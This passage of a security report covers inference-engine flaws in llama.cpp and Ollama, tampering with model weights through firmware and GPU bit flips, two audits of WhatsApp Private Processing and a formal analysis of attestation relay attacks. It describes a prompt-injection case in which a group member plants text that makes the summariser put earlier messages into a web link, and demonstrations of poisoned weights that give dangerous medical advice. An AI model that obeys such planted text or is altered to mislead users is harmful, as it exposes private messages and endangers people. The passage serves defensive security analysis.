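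This parser has needed repeated repairs. In 2024, Talos, Cisco's security research group, showed that a crafted GGUF file could run code. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* reports that the project fixed another set of file-parsing flaws within six days of hearing about them. NIST's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* identifies the project's 2025 fix for an overflow in the function that opens GGUF files. That fix missed some places, and a crafted file could still write at least 528 bytes of an attacker's data past the end of a block of memory, according to a later project advisory on Intruder. In May 2026, Openwall's *Security Advisory* described several more flaws, including a header value with no upper limit.

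Cyera also found that a crafted model file could make an Ollama server leak its memory to someone who had not logged in. On a shared server, that memory might hold other users' prompts. Suiche's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a post by his AI agent, traces the leak to quantization, the step that shrinks a model by rounding its weights.

### Disclosure and repair

Tokarev and Itach sent their first report to the llama.cpp project in July 2025. The project closed several of their reports without a fix, and MITRE, which runs the CVE numbering system, did not assign numbers despite months of follow-up. The researchers then went to VulnCheck, which can also issue CVE numbers and did so in May 2026. On 1 June, five of the ten flaws were still in the latest version. The table shows the status of the flaws that the researchers discuss individually.

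| Flaw | What an attacker must influence | State on 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Server use-after-free | Timed network requests | Not repaired |
| Same error, six other request types | Timed network requests | Not repaired |
| Overflow when reserving memory for a batch of text | A size setting passed to the library | Not repaired |
| Overflow when restoring a saved session | A saved session file | Not repaired |
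| Out-of-bounds read when restoring a saved session | A saved session file | Repaired |
| Android use-after-free | App inputs and timing | Partly repaired |

By then, the project had known about the batch overflow for more than ten months. The Android history is also discouraging. The project replaced the faulty sample code on 17 December 2025 and four days later added the server option that contains the new use-after-free.

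This account comes only from the researchers. The project's build numbers show that between late December 2025 and early May 2026 it fixed both file-parsing flaws listed on Intruder, so it was not ignoring security reports in general. It may have considered the Cyera reports less urgent, or had too few people to handle them.

Tokarev and Itach published their own patches for the five remaining flaws, and MITRE's record for the main server flaw lists no other fix. That record lists affected versions only up to build 9060, although the researchers found the flaw in build 9445. A company that checks its software against that range could wrongly conclude that the newer build is safe. On 7 August, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) still listed its llama.cpp package as needing evaluation. Until a fix is released, operators can avoid both server flaws by leaving the idle option off.

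### Flaws that spread by copying

Pickle is also dangerous in network messages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes inference servers that unpickled whatever they received through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Anyone who could reach that connection could make the server run a command.

The pattern began with a flaw in Meta's Llama framework that received severity scores of 6.3 and 9.3, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025). Meta fixed its version, but other developers had already reused the code, sometimes line for line. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* names NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, vLLM, SGLang and Modular Max among the affected projects. Cyber Security News listed SGLang's fix as incomplete.

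Copied code is harder to fix than a shared library. When llama.cpp fixes its core, Ollama can update to the new version. A project that has pasted in someone else's file cannot update this way, and tools that check library version numbers will not detect the copy. The apps that copied llama.cpp's old Android sample have the same problem.

Flaws like these were largely outside the scope of the WhatsApp audit, so its report does not amount to a check of the inference engine.

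### Changing a model after it has loaded

An attacker who gets into an inference engine can also change how the model behaves. In August 2026, NVIDIA patched a flaw in its NemoClaw software after researchers used the flaw to reach Ollama and make a lasting change to a model's behaviour (eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026)).

The security company Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA on a similar attack one layer further down and published the results on 29 October 2026. Firmware (the software built into hardware components), the operating system and drivers together control the memory that holds a running model. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that an attacker could bias the model through any of these layers, and that the host machine is the easiest target.

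In *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes two demonstrations in which the researchers changed a model's weights remotely. In one, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and users would notice nothing.

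Companies usually check a model file's hash or signature before loading it. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), uses the term "integrity gap" for the difference between the file that passed this check and the weights later in use. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can narrow this gap if the firmware in its trusted computing base, such as Intel's TDX firmware, is sound.

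The demonstrations show what an attacker can do with privileged access to the machine. NVIDIA has published worrying evidence about how easily an attacker could gain that access. Its security researchers examined the firmware of baseboard management controllers, small processors that let administrators control a server remotely even when it is switched off. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits (NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*).

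NVIDIA was less receptive to the Eclypsium test. A spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. Eclypsium sells firmware security, so it has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. On its *AI Infrastructure* product page, it offers to check GPU servers before installation and monitor them afterwards. It also joined NVIDIA's start-up programme in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium briefed the US agencies NSA and CISA.

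Academic work supports the claim that small changes in memory can alter a model. Researchers at the University of Toronto repeatedly accessed parts of a GPU's memory until electrical interference flipped a nearby bit (University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*). They targeted a weight's exponent, which sets its scale. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. One such flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*. Eclypsium's altered models are more troubling because they still gave plausible answers, whereas an operator would soon notice a model that was almost always wrong.

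### Faults in the weights themselves

Even a perfect audit of llama.cpp would show only that the program computes the answers the model's weights specify. Suppose someone trains a model to tell people with chest pain to stay at home and publishes it as a valid GGUF file. The parser reads the file correctly, no memory error occurs, and the hash matches the one the publisher released. The model gives the same dangerous advice as in Eclypsium's demonstration, but a reviewer of llama.cpp's code would find nothing wrong because the fault is in the weights.

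Testing a model's answers before launch covers only the original weights, which an attacker may alter later. An investigator who sees a bad answer can check whether it came from the published model or the machine by running the same prompt on a clean machine with the published weights and the same random choices. If the bad answer appears again, the problem is probably in the published model. If it does not, the first machine is suspect. The investigator should not rely on that machine to check its own memory, because an attacker who controls it can falsify the result.

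## WhatsApp Private Processing: two audits of one confidential AI service

In WhatsApp Private Processing, the user's phone should send no messages until it has checked the server's attestation and a transparency proof signed by Cloudflare. Before launch, Meta hired two security firms to look for ways around these checks. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes Trail of Bits' 28 findings, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's 21. Only seven problems appear in both reports.

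### The path of a message batch

Suppose a user wants a summary of the unread messages in a group chat. The messages stay on the phone until the user taps a button, and then they take the following route.

1. The app needs a token from Meta's Anonymous Credential Service (ACS), which it usually fetches in advance. The user has to be logged in to get one, so Meta can limit each person's use of the service. Meta should not be able to tell whose token it is when the app later spends it.
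2. The app assembles the batch, which contains a random identifier, the phone's country setting, and the messages in order with their senders' display names. It leaves out photos, recordings and messages that have disappeared.
3. The app encrypts the batch in two layers. Only the orchestrator, a confidential virtual machine (CVM) that coordinates the work, can remove the inner layer. Only Meta's gateway can remove the outer one. The app sends the result to a relay that the internet company Fastly operates.
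4. Fastly forwards the request to Meta without the phone's network address. Meta's gateway removes the outer layer and passes the contents, which it still can't read, to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator decrypts the messages and sends them over a new encrypted connection to a second CVM. This machine uses an NVIDIA H100 to run Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published.
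6. The orchestrator sends the summary to a third CVM, where a private Meta model checks that it complies with Meta's standards. The summary then returns to the phone by the same route.

The relay uses the Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) standard. Fastly sees the phone's IP address but can't read the request, while Meta processes the request without seeing the address.

The phone checks only the orchestrator's attestation. The orchestrator checks the other two CVMs on the phone's behalf, but they do not check the orchestrator. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe how an insider might exploit this by briefly replacing the orchestrator with a hostile program, using it to break into a model's CVM, and then restoring the real orchestrator. The real orchestrator would then send users' messages to a compromised CVM. The model's CVM therefore has to withstand hostile requests.

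### What Meta promises

Meta has three main goals for the service. First, neither Meta nor anyone else may read the messages while the service handles them. Second, any attempt to weaken that protection must either stop the system from working or be publicly discoverable. Third, outside researchers must be able to check these guarantees. Meta also wants the service to retain no messages after a session and to prevent anyone from targeting a single user. NCC Group also assessed the promises that only the user can start a summary and that Meta can't use the messages for any other purpose.

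Non-targetability, Meta's promise about targeting, limits the damage from a break-in. Suppose an insider has compromised one of 100 identical orchestrators. If requests arrive anonymously and Meta spreads them evenly, the insider sees about 1% of everyone's requests and cannot choose whose. Reading everything one person sends would require compromising all 100 machines, which would be harder to hide. But an insider who can recognise that person's requests can steer them all to the compromised machine.

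### How each firm worked

Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks, or about 60 working days, on its audit. Its six consultants treated Meta's own engineers as potential attackers and had full access to the source code, the documentation and the machines Meta had deployed on its internal network.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review during the first half of 2025. Its specialists in cryptography, hardware and machine learning mostly read a copy of the source code taken at the start of the review. They also did some testing on Meta's development systems.

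Neither firm examined the systems of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA. Unlike Trail of Bits, NCC Group reviewed the filter that keeps private data out of the CVMs' logs and the containers that Meta was adding to isolate programs inside the CVMs. However, NCC Group did not consider in depth whether an insider could plant malicious code through Meta's build system, which was one of the attacks in Trail of Bits' threat model.

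Prompt injection was outside Trail of Bits' scope, but NCC Group found one way to use it. A person who joins a group late cannot see earlier messages, but could post text that tells the model to put those messages into a web link. If another member asked for a summary and clicked the link, the messages would go to the attacker's server. Meta fixed this by making the app show addresses in summaries as plain text. The model has no tools, so unlike the assistant in Comet, it could not have sent the messages itself.

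### Ways to single out a user

The app needs the public key of Meta's gateway to encrypt the outer layer. Both firms noticed that the app was fetching this key from Meta. Meta could have given every user a different key and then identified each user by the key that decrypted the request, even with the relay hiding the phone's address. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that Meta could have marked a target's traffic by giving that person's app a different choice of encryption algorithm.

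The app now downloads the gateway's key from Fastly in a short-lived file signed by Meta. Meta cannot give one user a different key unless Fastly cooperates.

The anonymous tokens had a similar weakness, because the app also fetched the token service's public key from Meta. Hess and colleagues found a second flaw in the tokens, which NCC Group did not report. In simplified form, the token service has a secret number k and publishes the point Y = kG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The protocol has four steps.

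1. The app picks a random string x and converts it into a point H(x). It hides this point with a random number r by sending B = H(x) + rG.
2. The service returns kB.
3. The app subtracts rY. Since kB = kH(x) + rY, this leaves kH(x).
4. Later, the app sends x through the anonymous relay, together with a hash of x and kH(x). The service calculates kH(x) for itself and accepts the token if the hashes match.

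The service saw only B when it issued the token, so it can't connect x to a user. But a dishonest service could return a random point to one targeted user in step 2. That user's token would then fail in step 4, which would reveal who had sent the request, and Meta could route the request to a compromised machine. The service now has to send a mathematical proof that it used the same k to calculate kB and Y, and the app rejects the token if the proof is wrong. Meta's software libraries already supported such proofs, but WhatsApp wasn't using them.

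Another unfixed weakness could let an insider use timing to link anonymous requests to a target. Meta has roughly 100 network entry points, each serving a region. An insider could direct all requests from the target's region to one data centre and reduce the number of machines running there. The insider could then compare the time when the target's app fetched a token with the times when anonymous requests arrived. To check a guess, the insider could send the target some messages and wait for a request to summarise them. Meta replied that it plans to change how the app fetches tokens, and that such timing attacks will become harder as more people use the service. The claim about growth is plausible for busy regions but less reassuring for quiet ones.

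Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that targeting a single user is infeasible unless Meta colludes with a company such as Fastly. This seems slightly too strong, because Meta could carry out the regional attack alone, though with only some chance of identifying the user. They are more cautious about collusion, noting that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so users ultimately depend on those companies' concern for their reputations.

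### What the measurement left out

Two of Trail of Bits' high-severity findings concerned data that the CVMs used but the AMD chip did not measure.

The first, TOB-WAPI-13, concerned the configuration file that an insider could have used to load malicious code. Each CVM receives this file from its host on a virtual disk, along with certificates and transparency proofs. The file set environment variables, named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD specifies a library to load before any other.

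An insider with access to the host could have hidden a program on this disk under the name evil.json. A script would have copied it into the CVM, because the script accepted any file in the transparency-proof folder whose name ended in .json. A line setting LD_PRELOAD would then have run the program with full administrator rights. The program could have replaced the summarisation service with a version that leaked users' messages through the logs.

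Meta now allows only a fixed list of variable names. Each value can have at most 50 characters and cannot include a slash, which rules out ordinary file paths. NCC Group had noticed the same unmeasured file but discussed only the risk of someone changing network addresses and port numbers in it, so it rated the impact as low.

The second finding, TOB-WAPI-17, involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. A virtual machine gets its tables from the hypervisor, and WhatsApp's measurement did not cover them. To test this, the consultants wrote a 176-byte table for a nonexistent device. When the virtual machine started, it ran the table's code, which wrote a number they had chosen to a memory address they had chosen. An attacker could have used the same method to read messages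 or encryption keys, or to run malicious code.

Meta fixed this by replacing the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The measured image now includes the expected hash of the ACPI tables, and the new bootloader checks the tables supplied by the host against it. Changing the expected hash to match different tables would change the measurement, which the phone can detect.

NCC Group found a different way for the hypervisor to interfere. Meta intended the CVMs to communicate only through a few controlled channels, but the CVMs automatically switched on any network card the hypervisor offered. On the machine NCC Group tested, the card had no internet address, yet the CVM had already sent 67,536 packets through it. Malicious code inside a CVM could have used such a card to send out private data, and the hypervisor could have used it to attack the card's driver.

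Meta added a rule that stops the CVMs from creating Ethernet devices. NCC Group had also recommended blocking other unexpected hardware, such as USB devices, but it mentions only the Ethernet rule in its retest. Trail of Bits raised a related concern about the input and output ports that the hypervisor could use, and Meta now permits only ports on an approved list.

Another gap was that the CVMs switched on the H100 GPU's confidential mode but never checked its attestation. An insider could have installed a device that imitated an H100, recorded the data and passed it to a real GPU. The CVMs now use NVIDIA's software to verify the GPU before they start the main service.

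### Genuine proofs for the wrong software

Some of the flaws would have let an attacker fool the app with genuine signatures. In one, TOB-WAPI-8, the app did not check the reported patch level against AMD's certificate. Meta has since fixed this flaw.

Hess and colleagues describe an insider who obtains an AMD chip with old firmware and uses a flaw disclosed in 2021 to load malicious firmware. The chip then signs a report that combines the correct WhatsApp measurement with a false, up-to-date patch level. The insider can use this report to intercept traffic inside Meta's network without breaking into any of the protected servers. AMD's certificates for individual chips last seven years, and nobody can revoke them one at a time, so the app itself has to reject the old firmware.

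The app also accepted old CVM images. It checked Cloudflare's signature on the transparency proof but ignored the date. If researchers found a flaw in an image and Meta replaced it, an attacker could have kept running the old image with its genuine proof. Meta could have blocked the image by updating the app, but NCC Group estimated that an update could take up to three months to reach users' phones.

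Adding an expiry date was difficult because the orchestrator must also check the dates of the other CVMs' proofs, and its clock comes from the hypervisor, which could set the time back to make an old proof look recent. To prevent this, Meta includes the phone's time in each request, and the orchestrator uses either that time or its own, whichever is later. When NCC Group checked the fix on 10 April 2025, every proof was valid for 90 days. Trail of Bits later recorded a limit of three weeks for CVM images, so Meta had probably shortened the period.

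Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, including logs for testing, and the app did not check which one a proof came from. An insider could have added a malicious image to a test log that nobody monitored, then used the resulting proof with real users. Meta responded by giving the app a list of trusted logs, but the firms disagree about whether this fully solves the problem. NCC Group concluded that the app now checks for the right type of CVM, while Trail of Bits wrote that the app still could not require a specific type and recommended a further change.

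NCC Group also found that a server could avoid the transparency check by sending no proof. The app noted that the proof was missing but continued, so an attacker could have used a modified image that was not in any log. A comment in the code showed that Meta's programmers already planned to remove this exception, which may partly explain why NCC Group rated the risk as low. The app now closes the connection if there is no proof.

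### Images that outsiders cannot rebuild

Even with these repairs, users depend on outside researchers to notice a malicious image in the log. In TOB-WAPI-18, Hess and colleagues warn that a single Meta engineer could have hidden malicious code so well that nobody was likely to find it.

The CVM images combined public Linux packages with programs that Meta had compiled internally. An engineer compiled the bootloader by hand, and the deployment process fetched the file from internal storage. Another engineer with access to that storage could have replaced the file with a slightly different version. In the auditors' example, the altered bootloader would check only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash when loading the next part of the system.

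Finding a malicious file that matches all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is impossible in practice. Matching only four bytes takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage. The altered bootloader would behave normally in tests, and its measurement would be in the public log. Researchers could detect the change only by disassembling the compiled program and noticing a tiny difference in the code.

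Meta now builds the images automatically and records where each component came from. It either compiles the programs from version-controlled source code or checks them against recorded hashes. This makes it much harder for one engineer to alter a file secretly. Outsiders still cannot rebuild the complete images from public source code, so Trail of Bits marked the finding as partially resolved. Meta shares the model weights and prompts only with reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements.

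Both firms also criticised the transparency log. Cloudflare signed and dated each set of entries, called an epoch, but nothing in one epoch depended on the epochs before it. Cloudflare could therefore have shown two researchers different versions of an old epoch, and they would have had to compare every epoch to notice. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that Meta's documents used the term "inclusion proof", which normally implies a log with stronger protection against such changes.

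Trail of Bits suggested a simple improvement. If D(n) is the log's hash at epoch n and T(n+1) is the new entry, the next hash should be

D(n+1) = SHA-256(D(n), T(n+1)).

Every hash would then depend on all the earlier entries, and two researchers with the same latest hash could be sure they had the same history. Meta said future versions would allow such cryptographic checks, but it had not made the change by the end of the audit. Until it does, the claim that nobody can secretly rewrite the log depends on Cloudflare's honesty.

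### What Meta repaired

When a client decides not to fix a problem, NCC Group labels it "risk accepted," while Trail of Bits calls it unresolved.

| Rating | Trail of Bits: resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved | NCC Group: fixed | Not fixed | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
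| **Total** | **16** | **4** | **8** | **16** | **1** | **4** |

Meta at least partly fixed every finding that either firm rated medium or high. Two high-severity findings remain partly open: outsiders cannot rebuild the images, and the app cannot confirm that an AMD chip belongs to Meta. The only finding that NCC Group marked "not fixed" also concerns who owns the chips.

Some of the problems deserve more attention than their low ratings suggest. One involves the tokenizer, which splits messages into pieces for the model. It looks up each piece in a table, so which parts of memory it reads depends on the text. AMD's encryption hides the contents of memory, but a malicious host can observe which parts a CVM uses and can pause it after each instruction. In principle, the host could use these patterns to reconstruct some of the words. Trail of Bits did not attempt the attack and rated the finding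 informational, but recommended further investigation. One proposed solution was to run the tokenizer on the phone. Meta said only that it would follow the research and continue to strengthen its systems.

Another unresolved finding involves the WhatsApp app rather than the servers. When the service returned certain errors, the app could record the response in its logs, which some Meta engineers can read. Meta's policy was to keep some of this data for 30 days and the rest for 90. Hess and colleagues warn that the responses might be sensitive because they come from inside the protected system. Meta replied that it relies on code review and on collecting as little data as possible.

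Encryption hides the words of a summary but not its length, which can also reveal something about the content. Insiders could train a model to add thousands of invisible characters whenever a conversation mentioned a certain topic, then watch the network for unusually long replies. Both firms recommended a padding method called Padmé, which makes replies of similar length the same size. NCC Group estimated that this would increase message size by about 12% on average. Meta considered the leak too small to justify the work.

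Meta left one flaw unfixed, but another repair made it less dangerous. The published hash of Meta's private files covers their contents and order, but not their names. An insider could therefore show reviewers a harmless-looking set of files, then rename them so that the CVM loaded the wrong one as a model. While the servers used pickle files, a renamed file could have run malicious code. Meta has since moved to vLLM, an open-source inference engine that does not load models from pickle files, though the wrong file could still change how the model behaves.

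### Comparing the two lists

The firms gave different ratings to most of the problems that they both found.

| Problem | Trail of Bits severity | NCC Group overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meta could give each user a different gateway key | Medium | Medium |
| The app ignored the patch level in AMD's certificate | High | Low |
| An unmeasured file set environment variables | High | Low |
| The app accepted proofs from the wrong log | High | Low |
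| The app accepted AMD chips that Meta did not own | High | Low |
| Proofs for old images did not expire | Informational | Medium |
| The size of encrypted messages revealed information | Low | Informational |

Part of the difference comes from the rating systems, because NCC Group combines impact, ease of attack and other factors into one rating. Both firms thought an attack using the patch-level flaw would be very harmful but hard to carry out. Trail of Bits rated the flaw as high severity and high difficulty, while NCC Group rated it as low overall risk.

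Severity ratings also depend on the auditor's judgment, as the problem with old images shows. NCC Group gave this problem the same scores for impact and ease of attack as the patch-level flaw, but rated its overall risk as medium. Trail of Bits rated it as informational. Trail of Bits reported eight high-severity findings and NCC Group reported none, so a customer who compared only these counts might conclude that Trail of Bits had examined a much more dangerous system.

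The small overlap suggests that neither list was complete. Together, the firms found 42 distinct problems: 21 that only Trail of Bits reported, 14 that only NCC Group reported, and seven that both reported. Biologists use a similar comparison to estimate the size of an animal population from two samples. If the audits had been independent and every flaw had been equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

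28 × 21 ÷ 7 = 84.

By this estimate, the two firms together would have missed half of the flaws. The estimate is very rough. The firms examined partly different components and differed on which minor problems to list, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. But some flaws are easier to find than others, so two teams are more likely to find the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same problem. A looser definition might, for example, match the network cards with the input and output ports. If that definition raised the overlap to ten, the estimate would fall to 59.

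The serious findings are more informative. NCC Group reported only four of the eight problems that Trail of Bits rated high severity. It left out the ACPI tables, the missing GPU check and the missing attestation nonce, and it discussed the images that outsiders cannot rebuild without listing them as a finding. NCC Group may not have missed all four, because Meta was already fixing problems during the review. For example, the review's scope included the type of bootloader that Meta used to fix the ACPI problem.

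Trail of Bits did not report the problem with the network cards or that leaving out the proof bypassed the transparency check. If Meta had hired only one of the firms, it might have launched the service with serious flaws that the other would have found. A third audit would probably have found more flaws.

### Publication and later changes

Both final reports are dated 26 August 2025. Trail of Bits gave Meta an earlier full version on 13 June and describes the August version as public at Meta's request. NCC Group's report is still marked "Client Confidential", so its date alone does not prove when it was released. Both probably became public on or soon after 26 August. Some sources give a later date of April 2026, which is when Trail of Bits published an article about the "now-public" audit.

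Meta kept changing the system after the main reviews. It began publishing the identities of its authorised servers in a Cloudflare log, and in August 2025 Trail of Bits confirmed that Meta had disabled a processor feature that can help attackers who share a machine with a CVM. Meta also began running the main service in a container inside the CVM, which NCC Group accepted as a fix for a finding that the service had unnecessary administrator rights.

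Trail of Bits reviewed only the design for these containers and identified a new risk. The CVM would report which container it was running, so an attacker who broke out of the container and took over the CVM could report a false measurement to hide the malicious software. To reduce this risk, Trail of Bits recommended that the CVM refuse to load any container without a valid transparency proof.

The April 2026 article gives the same repair totals as the August 2025 report, so it offers no evidence that Meta had closed any more findings. Hess and colleagues had also recommended further reviews as the service developed, including a review of the GPU checks once they were complete, but the article does not mention any such reviews.

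## A formal proof that attested connections can be relayed

When Trail of Bits first examined WhatsApp Private Processing, the servers' attestation reports contained no nonce, so an attacker could have reused a stolen report and its key indefinitely. The firm rated this finding (TOB-WAPI-7) high in both severity and difficulty. Meta added a nonce before launch, and the auditors marked the finding resolved. In March 2026, Sardar announced in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that a formal analysis by three researchers had found a different attack on connections of this kind, including Meta's. The attacker passes on a genuine report from one machine while the client connects to another. The extent of the threat to WhatsApp is disputable, partly because the researchers have since revised their description of Meta's design.

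### One theft, unlimited use

An ordinary web server that uses TLS encryption proves its identity with a certificate from a recognised authority. In attested TLS, the server writes its own certificate and puts the chip's attestation report inside it. The report has a field called "report data", which the server's software fills in. Before the repair, Meta's servers put only a hash of the certificate's public key there, so the phone could not tell how old the report was.

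Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers without access to the protected servers could have exploited this. The engineers buy an AMD processor, start the genuine WhatsApp image on it, and extract the private key with a malicious memory device. They then install a program in Meta's network, between the gateway and the protected servers. The program uses the stolen key to pose as the orchestrator and records the messages. It also connects to the real orchestrator, so users still get their summaries.

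Attacks on protected machines are often slow, unreliable or easy to notice, and some side-channel attacks need millions of signatures. But an attacker who has to succeed only once can work in a private laboratory, where nobody sees the failed attempts.

Meta's servers now make a new report for each connection and include client_random, a random number that the phone sends in its first TLS message. The 2025 audit report asked only for this and for controls on which chips Meta uses. Trail of Bits goes further in its 2026 article, recommending that developers attest to a value derived from the handshake transcript, the record of the messages that set up the connection. Sardar had thanked Hess for feedback on the relay attacks a month earlier, so their exchange may have influenced this advice.

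### Fresh but not bound

A nonce shows that a genuine machine made the report just now, but not that this machine is at the other end of the connection. The report shows this only if it is bound to the connection, meaning that it covers something unique to that connection.

Suppose the report covers both the phone's nonce and the server's public key, and an attacker has obtained the matching private key. The relay attack then works as follows.

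1. The phone opens a connection and sends its nonce. The attacker, who is on the route to the server, intercepts it.
2. The attacker opens a second connection to the genuine machine and sends the same nonce.
3. The genuine machine produces a report that covers the nonce and its public key, and returns it in a certificate.
4. The attacker passes the certificate to the phone. TLS requires the server to sign the handshake with the certificate's private key, and the attacker does so with the stolen one.
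5. The phone checks AMD's signature, the measurement, the patch level, the nonce and the public key. They are all correct.
6. The phone encrypts its messages with a key that it shares with the attacker.

The attacker needs a position on the route, a genuine machine that will answer, and the private key. For WhatsApp, that position must be behind Meta's gateway, because the phone's outer layer of encryption hides the handshake from everyone else. A Meta insider might have both the position and the machine, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to make it impossible to obtain the private key.

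What the report covers determines which attacks remain.

| What the report covers | Old report and its stolen key | Live relay with the attacker's own key | Live relay with a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key only (WhatsApp before the repair) | works | fails | works |
| Nonce only | fails | works | works |
| Nonce and public key | fails | fails | works |
| A value derived from the connection's final keys | fails | fails | fails |

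In the second row, the attacker can put the report in their own certificate without stealing anything, because the report contains no public key.

A related weakness allows diversion attacks, in which an attacker redirects a connection meant for one server to another machine. The second machine may run the same software and so produce a correct measurement. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes the problem to a protocol that checks the software's integrity but not the server's location. WhatsApp's app had this weakness too, because it accepted AMD chips that Meta did not own. Meta has only partly fixed it.

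### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, modelled seven choices of report data using ProVerif, a program that searches for formal proofs automatically. If ProVerif can't prove a property, it may produce a sequence of steps that violates the property.

The property in this case concerns keys. Let *ev* be an attestation report, *x* the key on the connection where the client accepts it, and *y* the key on the connection where the genuine server issued it. For every *ev*, *x* and *y*, the researchers require

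Client(*ev*, *x*) and Server(*ev*, *y*) ⇒ *x* = *y*.

A relay breaks this rule because it uses two connections with different keys. TLS 1.3 produces several keys in turn, so the researchers tested the rule at three levels:

- **Level 1** uses the secret that the two sides compute from their key exchange.
- **Level 2** uses the client's handshake key, which also depends on the complete first message from each side.
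- **Level 3** uses the client's application key, which depends on every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake. This key encrypts the user's data.

A design that meets one level also meets the levels below it. The early exporter is a value that both sides compute from the client's opening message. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) gives the following results.

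| Report data | Where the researchers found it | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Client's TLS nonce | Meta, in their original list | None |
| 2. Separate attestation nonce | No product listed | None |
| 3. Early exporter | No product listed | 1 |
| 4. Server's public key | No product listed | None |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product listed | 1 |
| 6. Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype | None |
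| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A proposed internet standard, since withdrawn | 1 |
| The researchers' proposed repair | – | 2 |

In March, the researchers had reported that every mechanism failed even at level 1, so the later results are slightly more favourable. The table also doesn't show that some attacks are much harder than others. Mechanism 1 fails against an attacker with no stolen key, while Sardar acknowledges that designs covering the server's public key fail only if the private key leaks.

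No mechanism reaches level 3, because the server would need to know the application key before writing the report. The report travels inside the server's certificate, and the key depends on that certificate, so the server can't compute the key until the report exists. Sardar and colleagues conclude that level 3 may be impossible during the handshake without further assumptions.

Their proposed repair adds a new cryptographic value to the report and changes the message in which the server signs the handshake. They say this is not enough, because the level 2 key encrypts only the client's last handshake message. They therefore recommend attesting after the handshake, when the application key exists and a report can cover a value derived from it. The client would not send its data until it had checked that report.

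### What a symbolic proof assumes

ProVerif works with symbols rather than actual numbers. In such a model, encryption reveals nothing to anyone without the key, and two different messages never have the same hash. The attacker can read, block, alter or invent any message on the network. The model leaves out timing, message lengths and programming mistakes, so the attacker can't obtain a private key unless the analyst explicitly allows it, as Sardar and colleagues did for the certificate's key.

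These simplifications matter most when a tool reports that a protocol is secure. Here the tool found attacks, and an attack that works against perfect cryptography also works against real cryptography. The attacks apply to the product only if the model matches it and a real attacker can obtain whatever the attacker is given in the model. The researchers limited their claims to connections in which only the server proves its identity.

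Hess confirmed to Sardar that Trail of Bits had used no formal methods at WhatsApp, and Sardar presents the missed attack as evidence that auditors should use them. That conclusion is reasonable for the handshake, which is short, precisely specified and easy to get subtly wrong. But the same model would not have revealed any of the flaws in WhatsApp's configuration file or hardware tables, which are not part of the handshake. Formal analysis would have added to the twelve weeks of review but replaced little of it.

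### Which design Meta uses

The analysis is weakest on Meta itself. The researchers did not have the source code that Trail of Bits read, and they cite Meta's public white paper for its design. On 5 September 2026, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) still listed Meta under mechanism 1, the nonce alone. If that were correct, an insider could relay reports without stealing any key, and fixing TOB-WAPI-7 would have made this attack easier.

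It is probably wrong for the current service. According to the October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the report data contains a hash of the public key and a hash of a bundle that includes the phone's nonce. Sardar and colleagues had already moved Meta to mechanism 6 later in September, citing an "updated spec", but still called it vulnerable. Either Meta changed its design or an earlier description left out the public key. An omission seems more likely, because the auditors found the key in the report data before the repair and Meta had no obvious reason to remove it.

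Mechanism 6 is not an exact match either, since Meta takes its nonce from the TLS handshake instead of sending a separate one. The March announcement covered Meta's exact combination, a TLS nonce with the server's public key, and reported that it failed. Sardar also claimed there, without giving a reason, that Meta's use of a TLS nonce gives no freshness, which contradicts the auditors' decision to close the finding. If the phone picks a new random number for each connection and finds it in the report, the report can't be an old one, whichever field carried the number.

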